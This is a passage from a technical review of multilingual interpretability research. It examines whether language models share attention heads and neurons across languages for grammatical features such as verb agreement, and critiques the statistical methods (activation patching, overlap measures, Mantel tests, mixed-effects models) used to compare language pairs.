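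*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) compares 29 languages that differ in how much present-tense verbs change with the person and number of the subject. In 24 of them, which the paper calls conjugating languages, the verb changes, as in Spanish *hablo* ("I speak") and *hablas* ("you speak"). In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, the verb stays the same. Swedish, for example, uses *talar* for "speak" with every subject. English is in between because it adds an ending only in the third person singular (*she speaks*).

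The study examined six generative models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It compared attention heads rather than neurons. Each layer has many attention heads, and one head could, for example, carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb's ending.

Gidi and colleagues measured each head's contribution using activation patching, which replaces part of a model's computation with the same part from a different run. Their prompts asked for the conjugation of a verb, in the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense", followed by a pronoun. Take the Spanish verb *meter* ("to put"), which becomes *metes* after *tú* ("you") and *meto* after *yo* ("I"). A test of the *tú* form works as follows:

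1. Run the model on the prompt with *tú*, the "clean" prompt, and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on the prompt with *yo*, the "corrupted" prompt.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing the output of one head with its saved output from the clean prompt.
4. Measure how far this moves the model's prediction from *-o* towards *-es*, then repeat with the next head.

The researchers kept only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last word piece, such as *met-o* and *met-es*. For one tokenizer, they rejected *conocer* ("to know") because its forms split into *con-oz-co* and *con-oces*. They also removed examples that the model got wrong, so the results describe how models conjugate verbs when they succeed. Each combination of language and model needed at least 50 usable prompts. Of the 34 languages they began with, Irish, Welsh, Persian, Slovenian and Ukrainian did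 not meet these requirements in any model.

### Two measures of recovery

There were two ways to score a head. Target-logit recovery measures how much the replacement raises the logit of the correct word piece, meaning the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For $n$ prompts, it is:

$$M_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i^{\text{patched}} - L_i^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

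Here $L_i$ is the logit of the correct piece for prompt $i$. The other score, minimal-pair recovery, also takes the competing ending into account. If $\Delta$ is the average logit of the correct ending minus that of the competing one, then:

$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose that *-es* scores 4 points higher than *-o* in the clean run and 2 points lower in the corrupted run. If patching a head puts *-es* ahead by 1 point, the difference has moved 3 of the 6 points back towards the clean run, so the recovery is 0.5.

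Minimal-pair recovery requires two different verb endings, so it does not work for Swedish. Target-logit recovery can still be used because changing *jag* ("I") to *han* ("he") can change the model's confidence in *talar*, even though *talar* is correct with both. Gidi and colleagues therefore used target-logit recovery for all comparisons involving languages whose verbs do not change with the subject.

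The scores form a grid with one number for each head in each layer. To compare two languages in a model, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the absolute values in the two languages' grids. Like neuron overlap, this measure ignores direction, so a head counts as shared even if it promotes the correct ending in one language and suppresses it in the other.

### Conjugating languages share attention heads

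Among the conjugating languages, the average correlation under minimal-pair recovery was 0.59. It was positive for every contrast between persons or numbers:

| Contrast | Does the English verb change? | Average similarity in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| I / you (singular) | No | 0.69, 0.63 |
| We / they | No | 0.52, 0.50 |
| I / he | Yes | 0.60, 0.64 |
| He / they | Yes | 0.56, 0.54 |

In each model, the similarity was positive for most language pairs, including pairs that are not closely related. This is some evidence that languages can share the mechanism without belonging to the same genus, though 20 of the 24 conjugating languages are Indo-European.

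Similarity was higher and less variable under minimal-pair recovery than under target-logit recovery. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share the mechanism for choosing an ending more than they share the wider process of predicting a suitable word. The difference must come from subtracting the score of the competing ending, because dividing by the denominator of $M_{\text{pair}}$ rescales every head's score by the same amount, which does not affect a Pearson correlation. The subtraction cancels any effect that raises both endings equally, such as a head that makes Spanish verb endings in general more likely. Such effects could be real parts of how the model handles each language, as Gidi and colleagues believe, or they could be noise.

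Under target-logit recovery, conjugating languages were much more similar to each other than to non-conjugating ones. The order was the same in all five model families. This is difficult to explain by genus or overall similarity, because German and Icelandic are in the conjugating group with Turkish and Hungarian, while Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which are also Germanic, are not.

The main weakness of this comparison is that similarity was also low among the four non-conjugating languages. Gidi and colleagues see this as evidence that their method does not simply detect a general mechanism for predicting words. But three of the six pairs are between Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which are so closely related that a reliable measure should show high similarity between them in most respects. When the verb never changes, replacing the pronoun may have little effect on the prediction, leaving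 a grid of scores that is mostly noise. Such a grid would have a low correlation with any other, whatever the languages have in common.

A split-half test, with different Danish verbs in each half, could settle this. If the two Danish grids hardly resembled each other, a low correlation between Danish and German would not mean that the model uses different heads for the two languages. Gidi and colleagues do not report such a test.

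### English in the third person singular

English allows a comparison within one language. In all six models, English resembled the conjugating languages more in contrasts that involve the third person singular, where the English verb changes form, than in other contrasts. The difference was largest in Gemma and BLOOM and smallest in Mistral and the older of the two Llama models. Typological distance, genus, script and the amount of English training text cannot explain it, because they are the same whether the subject is "she" or "they".

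The figures for the conjugating languages suggest that the shift in English does not come from the contrasts themselves, as it could if "I" and "he" produced more similar results across languages than "I" and "you" did. Among those languages, average similarity is 0.59 both for the contrasts in which the English verb changes and for those in which it does not. However, these figures come from minimal-pair recovery, whereas the English comparison used target-logit recovery.

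Noise could still explain part of the shift. Patching should have a clearer effect when the model has to choose between *speak* and *speaks* than when *speak* is correct either way. The English grid would then be more reliable in the third person singular, and would correlate more strongly with the grid of every language whose grid is also reliable.

The heads' attention patterns offer some independent evidence. Gidi and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring heads for each language and measured where they attended when the model was about to predict the ending. Under target-logit recovery, heads in conjugating languages gave 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in non-conjugating languages. This makes sense if the heads carry information to the verb about its subject, which a Swedish verb does not need.

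They also report that heads shared by two conjugating languages distributed their attention very similarly in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. But this figure compares only three numbers, the shares of attention given to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and "everything else" receives by far the largest share in all groups. Even the average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the measure can barely distinguish heads that serve agreement from heads that do not.

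Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately and found that agreement mostly involved feed-forward neurons. Gidi and colleagues did not study the feed-forward part, but note that it may interpret or strengthen the information from the heads. Two languages could use the same heads to find the subject but different feed-forward neurons to choose an ending.

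### Overall similarity or the relevant feature

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that, among languages with number agreement on verbs, overlap rises with overall syntactic similarity. Gidi and colleagues found that having agreement matters, but did not test whether overall typological distance would explain their results equally well. The two findings could both be right if a model needs an agreement mechanism only for languages that have agreement, and shares more of it between those that also have similar word order, because the subject is then in a similar place relative to the verb.

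The same distinction applies to the 43-language study. It compared two languages on a category only if both had labelled examples of it, so the presence of the category hardly varied, but the way the languages mark it did. For gender, a more relevant measure than overall similarity might combine the number of genders with whether adjectives and verbs agree with the noun. For case, it might include the number of cases and whether a single ending marks both case and number. WALS has chapters on the number of genders and cases, so researchers could build such measures and compare them with lang2vec's general score.

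Comparing Icelandic with Norwegian and Turkish would be a good test for agreement. Icelandic and Turkish verbs agree with their subjects, but Norwegian verbs do not. Icelandic is closely related to Norwegian and unrelated to Turkish. If having subject-verb agreement matters most, Icelandic should share more of its agreement mechanism with Turkish than with Norwegian. Genus and shared vocabulary both predict the opposite. Gidi and colleagues' data include all three languages, so the only new experiment needed would be a check that the Norwegian results are reliable.

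## Pre-training data volume and model size

Researchers can choose the amount of training text in each language, unlike the languages' genus or typological features. Stańczak and colleagues found that languages with more training text share more neurons with other languages. Later experiments suggest that the balance between languages and the order in which a model learns them also affect this sharing. The effect of model size is less clear, partly because the usual measure of overlap changes with size.

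### The correlation with corpus size

Stańczak and colleagues used the published CC-100 figures as each language's corpus size for XLM-R, and the size of its Wikipedia for m-BERT. For each category and model, they averaged each language's neuron overlap with all the other languages, then calculated Spearman's correlation between these averages and corpus size.

They describe the correlation as very high and conclude that overlap grows "proportionally" to the amount of data. Spearman's correlation cannot show proportionality, because it only compares rankings. It would be perfect even if overlap rose from 19% to 20% while the corpus grew a thousandfold.

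Their explanation is that more text gives a model better representations of a language, and that better representations are also more shared. XLM-R-base seems to support this, since it was trained on far more text than m-BERT and has more overlap on average. But m-BERT was trained on encyclopedia articles and XLM-R on web pages, and XLM-R's vocabulary is about twice as large. Any of these differences could affect overlap.

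Averaging by language also loses information about pairs. The overlap between English and Irish counts equally towards both languages' averages, although English has more than 300 times as much text in CC-100. The correlation therefore does not show whether both languages in a pair need plenty of text to share neurons, or only one does.

### Other explanations for the correlation

At least three other explanations are possible. They are inferences from the design of the study, which did not test them.

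Languages with large corpora, many of them Germanic, Romance or Slavic, tend to have more close relatives in the sample than languages with little text, such as Irish and Basque. Suppose that overlap for grammatical number is 30% between languages of the same genus and 18% between all others, regardless of how much training data each language has. A Slavic language with nine relatives among the other 36 languages would average 21%, while Irish, with none, would average 18%.

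The ten Slavic languages could provide a better test, because each has the same number of relatives in the sample, but Russian has about 65 times as much text as Belarusian in CC-100. If average overlap still rose with corpus size among these languages, the number of relatives could not explain the increase.

Treebank size could still be responsible, because small treebanks make the neuron lists less reliable. Languages with little text online also tend to have small treebanks, and dropping rare lemmas removes a larger share of a small treebank. Suppose lists from two halves of a treebank share 60% of their neurons for most languages but only 30% for Belarusian. If every pair of languages reaches a third of its maximum possible overlap, most pairs will overlap by 20%, but pairs that include Belarusian will overlap by only about 14%.

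A small pre-training corpus could make the probe's lists of neurons unreliable even if the treebank is large. If XLM-R has learned little Irish, its vectors may encode Irish number only weakly, and the probe will choose some neurons arbitrarily. More Irish text would then increase the measured overlap by making a shared representation easier to detect, without making it more shared. Split-half tests for each language would help distinguish a real increase in sharing from an increase in detectability.

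Outside grammar, *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding. Neurons associated with social bias overlap by 6.6% to 30.6% between languages, and the paper infers that models encode bias more similarly in languages with more training text. It compares only six language pairs, so relatedness or script could also explain the result. Data volume plays only a weak role in experiments that intervene on grammatical representations, which is another reason not to rely on the correlation alone.

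### Changing the mix of languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small generative models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally, so each one's share fell from 20% in the balanced mixture to 2.5% in the mixture with the most English. The vocabulary always came from equal amounts of text in each language, so it did not favour English more in some models than in others.

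The researchers studied the features of a cross-layer transcoder rather than neurons. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward parts using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they counted how many text sequences in each language activated it and calculated the entropy of these counts, much as LAPE does for neurons. They rescaled the entropy to run from 0, for a feature that responds to only one language, to 1, for a feature that responds equally often to all five.

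In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the mixture. A model trained on equal amounts of the four other languages, with no English, had the same pattern. Shared features therefore do not depend on having a dominant language, and they can develop even when most of the languages have a small share of the text. The pattern was absent in models with four layers, which suggests that it requires a certain depth.

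Overlap between the other languages' features and those of English rose from 77% to 84% as the proportion of English in the training mixture increased. The other languages therefore overlapped more with English when they had a smaller share of the text, which does not fit a simple rule that a language shares more when it has more text. Perhaps the model reuses more of what it has learned from the dominant language when it has little text in another. But these features represent vocabulary and topic as well as grammar, so the same might not be true of number or case.

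A larger corpus might also increase sharing because it is likely to contain more passages that also appear in translation. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports an experiment with Finnish–English models that makes this explanation less likely. Adding more translated text had no notable effect on the number of neurons the two languages shared, although it seemed to reduce the number specific to one language.

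Research on scaling laws, which predict how a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow, raises two further problems. *ATLAS* (2025) reports diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili once training began to repeat the same text. XLM-R repeats its smallest corpora many times, so neither corpus size nor the number of training examples fully measures how much useful data a language has. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) found that languages' effects on one another were unstable in training runs of fewer than 25 billion word pieces but became predictable in longer ones. Both studies measured prediction errors, not internal representations, but the second result is still a reason to be careful about generalising from small experiments.

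### Introducing English after another language

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues trained small 12-layer models, each on English and one other language, and varied when they introduced English. The 15 other languages ranged from German, whose syntax is closest to English, to Japanese, whose syntax is the most distant. The corpus for each language had one billion word pieces.

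Every model trained for 64,000 steps. The researchers introduced English at the start, or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps, and trained on both languages from then on. If half of each mixed batch was English, the first language received as much training as English in the first condition and seven times as much in the last. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, stayed constant after a short warm-up so that a late start for English would not also mean smaller updates. The researchers also tried to remove sentences that mixed languages, since these could link the two languages directly. They removed about 48 million sentences from the Indonesian data alone.

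They selected English grammar neurons with the same kind of t-test as Kryvosheieva and colleagues, but took the top 5% of neurons in each attention and feed-forward component, which gave 3,223 neurons for each phenomenon in each model.

They then compared these neurons across models to find out whether models whose first languages have similar syntax use the same neurons for English. For example, they counted how many of the English grammar neurons in the German–English model were also English grammar neurons in the Japanese–English model. The 15 models gave 105 such comparisons. This is different from measuring the overlap between English and German within one model.

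Neuron positions in separately trained models are normally arbitrary, but they may correspond if the models start from the same random weights, because the neuron at a given position can then develop similarly in each model. To account for overlap present before training, the researchers applied the same selection method to untrained models with identical random seeds. They then calculated the partial correlation between overlap and syntactic distance, controlling for the overlap in the untrained models.

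When the models learned both languages from the start, overlap was not significantly related to syntactic distance (a partial correlation of 0.12). When English came later, the correlation was between −0.23 and −0.26, so models whose first languages differed more in syntax tended to share fewer English grammar neurons. The researchers also tested priming, which puts a first-language translation before each English sentence. With priming, the correlation was stronger the later English began, reaching −0.37 when it began after 48,000 steps.

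The researchers also trained English-only models with the same vocabularies as the bilingual ones. These showed no significant correlation, so differences in how the vocabularies split English words are unlikely to explain the bilingual result. Shared ancestry might still contribute to it, because the distances rely partly on values that lang2vec predicts from related languages.

The relationship is also fairly weak. Even in the condition with the strongest correlation (−0.37), distance accounts for about 14% of the variation in the rankings (0.37² ≈ 0.14). The p-values appear to treat all 105 comparisons as independent, although each model is part of 14 of them.

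When English training starts later, the first language gets more training and English gets less. The number of shared neurons fell as English training started later, which Issam and colleagues attribute to the models' weaker English. Less reliable neuron lists could also reduce the number of shared neurons, but random noise would tend to hide a correlation with distance rather than create one.

To separate the effect of training order from that of data volume, the researchers trained more models on the same unequal amounts of text but mixed the languages from the start. Priming improved or worsened these models' judgements of English sentences less than it did those of models that learned the languages in sequence, so training order has its own effect. XLM-R and BLOOM learn all their languages together, so the results from models that learned English later may overstate how much a dominant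 language influences XLM-R and BLOOM.

The selected neurons contribute to grammatical judgements. Without priming, setting them to zero reduced accuracy on English sentence pairs by about three percentage points, compared with less than one for random neurons. With priming, the effect of disabling the attention neurons correlated with the first language's distance from English (−0.73 when English started last). The effect of disabling the feed-forward neurons did not correlate significantly with distance. This fits the researchers' view that attention carries information from the first-language sentence into the model's predictions about English.

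If these results extend to larger models, typological similarity and data volume interact. Similar syntax would matter more when the model has learned one language much better than the other, and might have little effect when training is balanced.

### Model size and compression

XLM-R-base and XLM-R-large learned from the same text, but XLM-R-large has about 3.5 times as many weights, not counting vocabulary embeddings. Stańczak and colleagues found more overlap between languages in the base model and suggest that this results from compression. In their explanation, a small model lacks the capacity to represent grammatical number separately for every language, so it has to learn a representation that many languages can use. A larger model has more room for separate representations.

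The evidence for this is mixed, since the proportion of significant pairs fell in most categories but rose sharply for number and part of speech. Raw overlap should also fall slightly in a wider model because chance overlap is lower. At the same level of sharing above chance, an overlap of 20% in XLM-R-base would correspond to about 18.6% in XLM-R-large.

Using lists of 50 neurons for both models could create a much larger difference. Suppose that every language encodes gender in the same 100 equally informative neurons in XLM-R-base, and in the same 133 in XLM-R-large, in proportion to its greater width. Two languages' lists of 50 would then overlap by an average of 50% in the base model but only 38% in the large one, although the languages fully share their representation of gender in both. Using lists of 67 neurons for the large model would remove this difference.

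Some research on newer models suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The increase was especially large between languages with different scripts. For the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either, so the result does not depend on a fixed list length.

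This does not directly contradict the results for XLM-R, because translated paragraphs share their whole meaning, while a probe for gender isolates one grammatical category. A larger model could share more of its representations of meaning across languages but still represent some grammatical categories separately. The two Claude models may differ in training data as well as size.

Training can change the amount of sharing even when model size stays about the same. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) found that the ratio of shared to language-exclusive neurons rose steadily from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 in models with about 7 billion parameters. The generations differ in several ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of data volume. It also means that comparing a small old model with a large new one cannot establish the effect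 of size.

### Changes in overlap during training

If limited capacity leads to sharing, languages might start with separate representations that merge as training continues. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for this in checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. They studied two versions of BLOOM, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and a small model of their own trained on equal amounts of text in 16 languages.

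One study looked at concepts such as "earthquake" and "joy" instead of grammatical categories. For each concept, the researchers collected English sentences with and without it and machine-translated them into the other languages. They then ranked feed-forward neurons by how well their activation predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, two languages eventually shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons on average. The model has roughly 98,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random lists of 500 would share only about 0.5%.

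Riemenschneider and Frank also tested whether these neurons affect what the model writes. They set the top neurons for a concept in Spanish to typical values for that concept, then let the model generate text without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, it wrote mainly in Spanish. After 400,000, the text was still related to the concept, but most of it was in English. Neurons identified from Swahili sentences never produced a notable amount of Swahili. The model thus seems to share concepts between languages, but the amount of training text in each language influences which one it uses to express them.

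The growth in overlap is consistent with compression but does not prove it. Most of the growth occurred in the first 100,000 steps, and the later checkpoints were almost indistinguishable. A model that has barely begun training does not represent "earthquake" well in any language, so its neuron lists would be unreliable and overlap little, regardless of its capacity. Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same data is a better test.

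Wang and colleagues made this comparison for grammar, using versions of BLOOM with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. All three have the same vocabulary and number of layers, and trained on about 341 billion word pieces from the same corpus. Their vectors differ in width, with 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 numbers. The researchers measured overlap for number, gender and part of speech at six, eight and four checkpoints respectively.

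Wang and colleagues expected overlap to increase steadily, but it did so only in the largest model. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, overlap almost disappeared at step 400,000 and then recovered. In the smallest model, it almost disappeared at step 600,000, the last checkpoint. Each model also got worse at English tasks at that point, and its performance in other languages was mostly no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that smaller models are more likely to pass through poor configurations of their weights during training, but acknowledge that faulty checkpoints could be the cause.

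The smallest model's apparent collapse is more likely due to a faulty file. Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two of its checkpoints because they appeared to be corrupted, and the last one they kept is from step 400,000. Wang and colleagues found clear overlap in the finished model when they used it to choose which layers to study. If the collapse was real, the model must have recovered in the short time between the last checkpoint and the end of training.

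The collapse in the 1.1-billion-parameter model is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues note that Blevins and colleagues (2022) found a similar temporary decline in XLM-R, which makes a real collapse more plausible. However, Wang and colleagues had already removed several duplicate BLOOM checkpoints, so errors in the released files were not rare. Training the model again with the same settings could settle the question.

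The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, as compression predicts. But chance overlap is also twice as high in the smallest model as in the largest, because a list of 50 dimensions covers twice as large a share of its vector. The result therefore has the same weakness as the comparison between the two versions of XLM-R. Repeating the analysis with lists proportional to each model's width would be a much stronger test.

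### Overlap and transfer in BLOOM

Wang and colleagues also tested whether neuron overlap is related to zero-shot transfer. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on English examples of XNLI and part-of-speech tagging, then tested it in other languages. The table gives the Pearson correlations. The "pairs" columns compare each language's overlap with English to its transfer performance, with all checkpoints combined. The "averages" columns use one average per checkpoint.

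| BLOOM version | XNLI, pairs | XNLI, averages | Tagging, pairs | Tagging, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

All six correlations for pairs are significant. The averages for the largest model are not, but they are based on only four checkpoints. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap is closely connected with transfer.

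Much of this connection could come from differences between checkpoints. Early in training, a model has learned little grammar and transfers poorly in every language. At a collapsed checkpoint, overlap and transfer are both very low. Combining these checkpoints with later ones would produce a positive correlation even if the languages that shared more neurons with English transferred no better within each checkpoint.

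The p-values also overstate the certainty of the results. For XNLI in the smallest model, the reported p-value matches a test with 42 independent observations, one for each of seven languages at six checkpoints. But all seven results at a checkpoint come from the same network, so one faulty checkpoint file would affect all seven. Calculating the correlation separately within each checkpoint would remove the effect of training progress, but would leave only seven languages for each XNLI test.

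## Separating three correlated predictors statistically

Stańczak and colleagues examined genus, typological similarity and data volume one at a time and found that each was associated with more neuron overlap. These separate associations cannot show which predictor matters, because the three are correlated with each other. Related languages share many typological features, and most languages with large corpora are European and have several relatives in the sample.

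Suppose that only genus affects overlap, with a correlation of 0.6, and that typological similarity has a correlation of 0.7 with genus. Typological similarity will then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 with overlap, although it has no effect of its own. A partial correlation removes the part that genus accounts for. With $Y$ for overlap, $X$ for typological similarity and $Z$ for genus, it is:

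$$r_{YX \cdot Z} = \frac{r_{YX} - r_{YZ}\, r_{XZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{YZ}^2)(1-r_{XZ}^2)}}$$

In this example the numerator is 0.42 − 0.42, so the partial correlation is zero.

Multiple regression makes the same kind of adjustment for all the predictors at once, but its estimates become less precise as the predictors become more correlated. If genus and data volume together explain a proportion $R^2$ of the variation in typological similarity, the variance of the estimated typology effect is $1/(1-R^2)$ times what it would be with uncorrelated predictors. An $R^2$ of 0.8 makes the variance five times as large and the standard error 2.2 times as large. Regression can therefore separate the predictors' effects only if the sample contains enough language pairs that depart from the correlation.

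### Pairs in which genus and typology disagree

About 32% of the languages that Ploeger and colleagues compared have their closest structural match in another family. Even two languages in the same family agreed on fewer than 60% of features on average in most of the 25 largest families.

However, these figures include languages that researchers can't study in a multilingual model. A language's closest match among 2,467 varieties may have no treebank and hardly any text online. In the 43-language study, where about three quarters of the languages are Indo-European, closest matches from other families are probably rarer.

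The way researchers measure typological distance also affects how well they can separate it from genus. When lang2vec fills gaps with values from related languages, it makes the two predictors more correlated. Ploeger and colleagues instead compare two languages only on the features recorded for both, then scale up the result:

$$d(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{209}{|s|} \sum_{f \in s} (A_f - B_f)^2}$$

Here $s$ is the set of features recorded for both languages, and 209 is the total number of yes-or-no features after splitting Grambank's six multi-valued word-order features. If 150 features are recorded for both languages and the languages differ on 30 of them, the distance is $\sqrt{(209/150) \times 30} \approx 6.5$. This assumes that the languages differ as often on the missing features as on the recorded ones, which may be wrong, but it does not assume that related languages are alike. Grambank's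 designers also avoided features that logically imply one another, so word order is less likely to dominate the distance by being counted repeatedly.

### Dependence between pairs

Forty-three languages form 903 pairs, and each language appears in 42 of them. (For the 42 languages in Stańczak and colleagues' appendix, the figures are 861 and 41.) If the probe selects Basque neurons unreliably, all 42 overlaps with Basque will be too low. A regression that treats the pairs as independent would count this one problem as 42 separate pieces of evidence.

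A simple model shows how much information is lost. Suppose that each overlap is the sum of a general average, an effect for each of the two languages and some independent noise. If the language effects have variance $\sigma_u^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, two pairs that share a language have a correlation of:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{2\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Each of the 903 language pairs shares a language with 82 others. If the overlaps of two pairs that share a language have correlation $\rho$, the 903 pairs estimate the average overlap only as precisely as $903/(1+82\rho)$ independent pairs would. That is about 98 pairs if $\rho$ is 0.1, and 35 if it is 0.3.

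Estimates of the effect of data volume have much the same problem, because data volume is a property of each language. Estimates for genus and typological similarity are less affected, because these predictors vary across the pairs that include a given language. For example, we can compare Russian's overlap with Polish to its overlap with Spanish, and anything unusual about Russian affects both.

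Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders (2007), in *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions*, note that ordinary regression, which ignores dependence between pairs, can easily have a false-positive rate above 50% when that dependence is moderate. The Holm–Bonferroni correction does not solve this, because it assumes that each test is valid.

Averaging the overlaps for each language, as Stańczak and colleagues did for data volume, leaves at most 42 data points, which are still not independent. The averages for Russian and Polish both include the Russian–Polish overlap, and the two languages may also have similar overlaps with other languages because they are related.

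### Mantel tests

A Mantel test accounts for pairs that share a language by shuffling the languages instead of the pairs. Consider Russian and Polish (Slavic), Spanish and Portuguese (Romance), and Basque, which has no known relatives. These five languages form ten pairs. Suppose the two same-genus pairs, Russian–Polish and Spanish–Portuguese, have the highest overlaps.

If we shuffle the ten overlaps freely, the two highest values can land on any two of the ten pairs. Only one of these 45 equally likely outcomes puts both values on the same-genus pairs, so the p-value is 1/45, or 0.022, which looks significant.

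Many of these shuffles are impossible if each language keeps its own set of overlaps. In 30 of the 45, the two highest values fall on pairs that share a language, such as Russian–Polish and Russian–Basque. In the real data, the two highest overlaps belong to pairs that share no language, and swapping the language names cannot change that.

The Mantel test shuffles only the language names. Five names have 120 possible orders, and eight of them leave the two highest overlaps on the same-genus pairs, because one can swap the two languages within either genus and swap the two genera. The p-value is therefore 8/120 = 1/15, or 0.067, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. This is the lowest p-value possible with this sample, however large the difference in overlap. Adding a second isolate would lower the minimum to 1/45.

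In general, the test uses the following statistic, where $x_{ij}$ is the predictor for languages $i$ and $j$, $y_{ij}$ is their overlap and $\pi$ is a reordering of the languages:

$$z_\pi = \sum_{i<j} x_{ij}\, y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

The p-value is the proportion of reorderings whose $z_\pi$ is at least as large as the value for the original order. With dozens of languages, researchers use a random sample of reorderings.

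A Mantel test is valid only if the languages are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them would be equally likely if the predictor had no effect. This is reasonable when testing whether overlap follows genus at all, but not when testing typological similarity if typology and overlap may both follow descent.

Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated this problem with geography in place of descent. They generated two unrelated variables, each of which tended to have similar values at nearby locations, and tested whether the variables were associated. At a 5% significance threshold, the false-positive rate was between 25% and 40% under the strongest spatial structure, and rose to 55% when they increased the number of locations from 50 to 200. In another simulation, which used the elevations of 196 places in Cameroon and a disease with a realistic spatial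 pattern, the rate was 27.5%.

The test can find a false effect because shuffling destroys the structure of the shuffled variable. The observed association is then compared with those expected when one variable has no spatial structure, which are usually much weaker. For languages, shuffling would separate the Slavic languages from one another. Suppose Slavic languages have similar word order and also share many neurons, but for another reason, such as common vocabulary. Almost no reordering would reproduce that coincidence, so the test would find an effect of word order.

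The partial Mantel test is meant to fix this by controlling for a third set of distances, such as genealogical ones. It replaces the simple correlation with the partial correlation above but shuffles in the same way. Guillot and Rousset found that its false-positive rate remained close to that of the simple test. Subtracting a linear effect of distance leaves most of the structure in place, and shuffling then destroys it. They advise against using either test when both variables may have such structure, as typology and overlap may.

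### Matrix regression with shuffled labels

Matrix regression extends the Mantel approach to several predictors. Researchers fit an ordinary regression to the language pairs but calculate p-values by shuffling language labels. The results depend heavily on which variable they shuffle. Shuffling the typological similarities would break their connection with genus, so the shuffled data would lack the collinearity that makes the real data hard to interpret. In simulations by Dekker and colleagues, a test that shuffled a predictor in this way and used the raw regression coefficient almost always produced a false positive when the predictors were strongly correlated. Shuffling the outcome instead made the test almost never detect an effect.

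Dekker and colleagues propose a method called double semi-partialing. To test typological similarity while controlling for genus and data volume, it works as follows:

1. Regress typological similarity on genus and data volume, and keep the residuals, which are the part of typological similarity that the other two cannot predict.
2. Regress overlap on these residuals, genus and data volume, and record the t-statistic for the residuals (the estimated effect divided by its standard error).
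3. Shuffle the language labels of the residuals only, and repeat the regression.
4. Do this many times, and count how often the shuffled t-statistic is at least as far from zero as the original.

In simulations with ten individuals and normally distributed data, the false-positive rate stayed close to the intended 10%, even with strong dependence and collinearity. It was too high when the data were very skewed and the predictors strongly correlated. Overlaps for mood or aspect could be that skewed if most language pairs are near chance and a few closely related pairs are far above it.

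The method still assumes that languages are exchangeable once the regression has accounted for the other predictors. Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022) point out in *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis do not control for non-independence* that shuffling labels accounts only for dependence between pairs that share a member. They report that the remaining dependence within larger groups increases false positives. The 43-language study has ten Slavic and eight Romance languages, and so 80 Slavic–Romance pairs. Many of these pairs share no language with each other, yet they could all have high overlap for the same reason, such as a long history of borrowing words from the same sources.

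### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model represents the dependence directly. The version that Hart and colleagues describe gives each language its own effect and adds the effects of both languages in a pair:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta x_{ij} + u_i + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of the predictor, $u_i$ is how much language $i$ raises or lowers the overlap of every pair it is in, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining noise. If Basque has an effect of −4 percentage points, the predicted overlap is 4 points lower for every pair that includes Basque. The language effects come from a common distribution, so the model pulls extreme estimates towards zero when there is little evidence for them.

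Unlike label shuffling, the model accounts for the dependence when it estimates the size of an effect and its uncertainty. Shuffling gives a better p-value, but the estimate still comes from a regression that ignores the dependence.

Language effects account only for dependence between pairs that share a language. To account for larger groups, researchers could add an effect $v_{gh}$ for each combination of genera $g$ and $h$, such as Slavic–Romance. The 80 Slavic–Romance pairs would then no longer count as 80 independent observations. The term would also let the advantage of sharing a genus differ between Slavic and Germanic, so the 45 Slavic pairs would be less likely to determine the overall estimate. Boguraev and colleagues fit a mixed-effects model in their study of causal interventions, which the next section covers.

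### Phylogenetic regression

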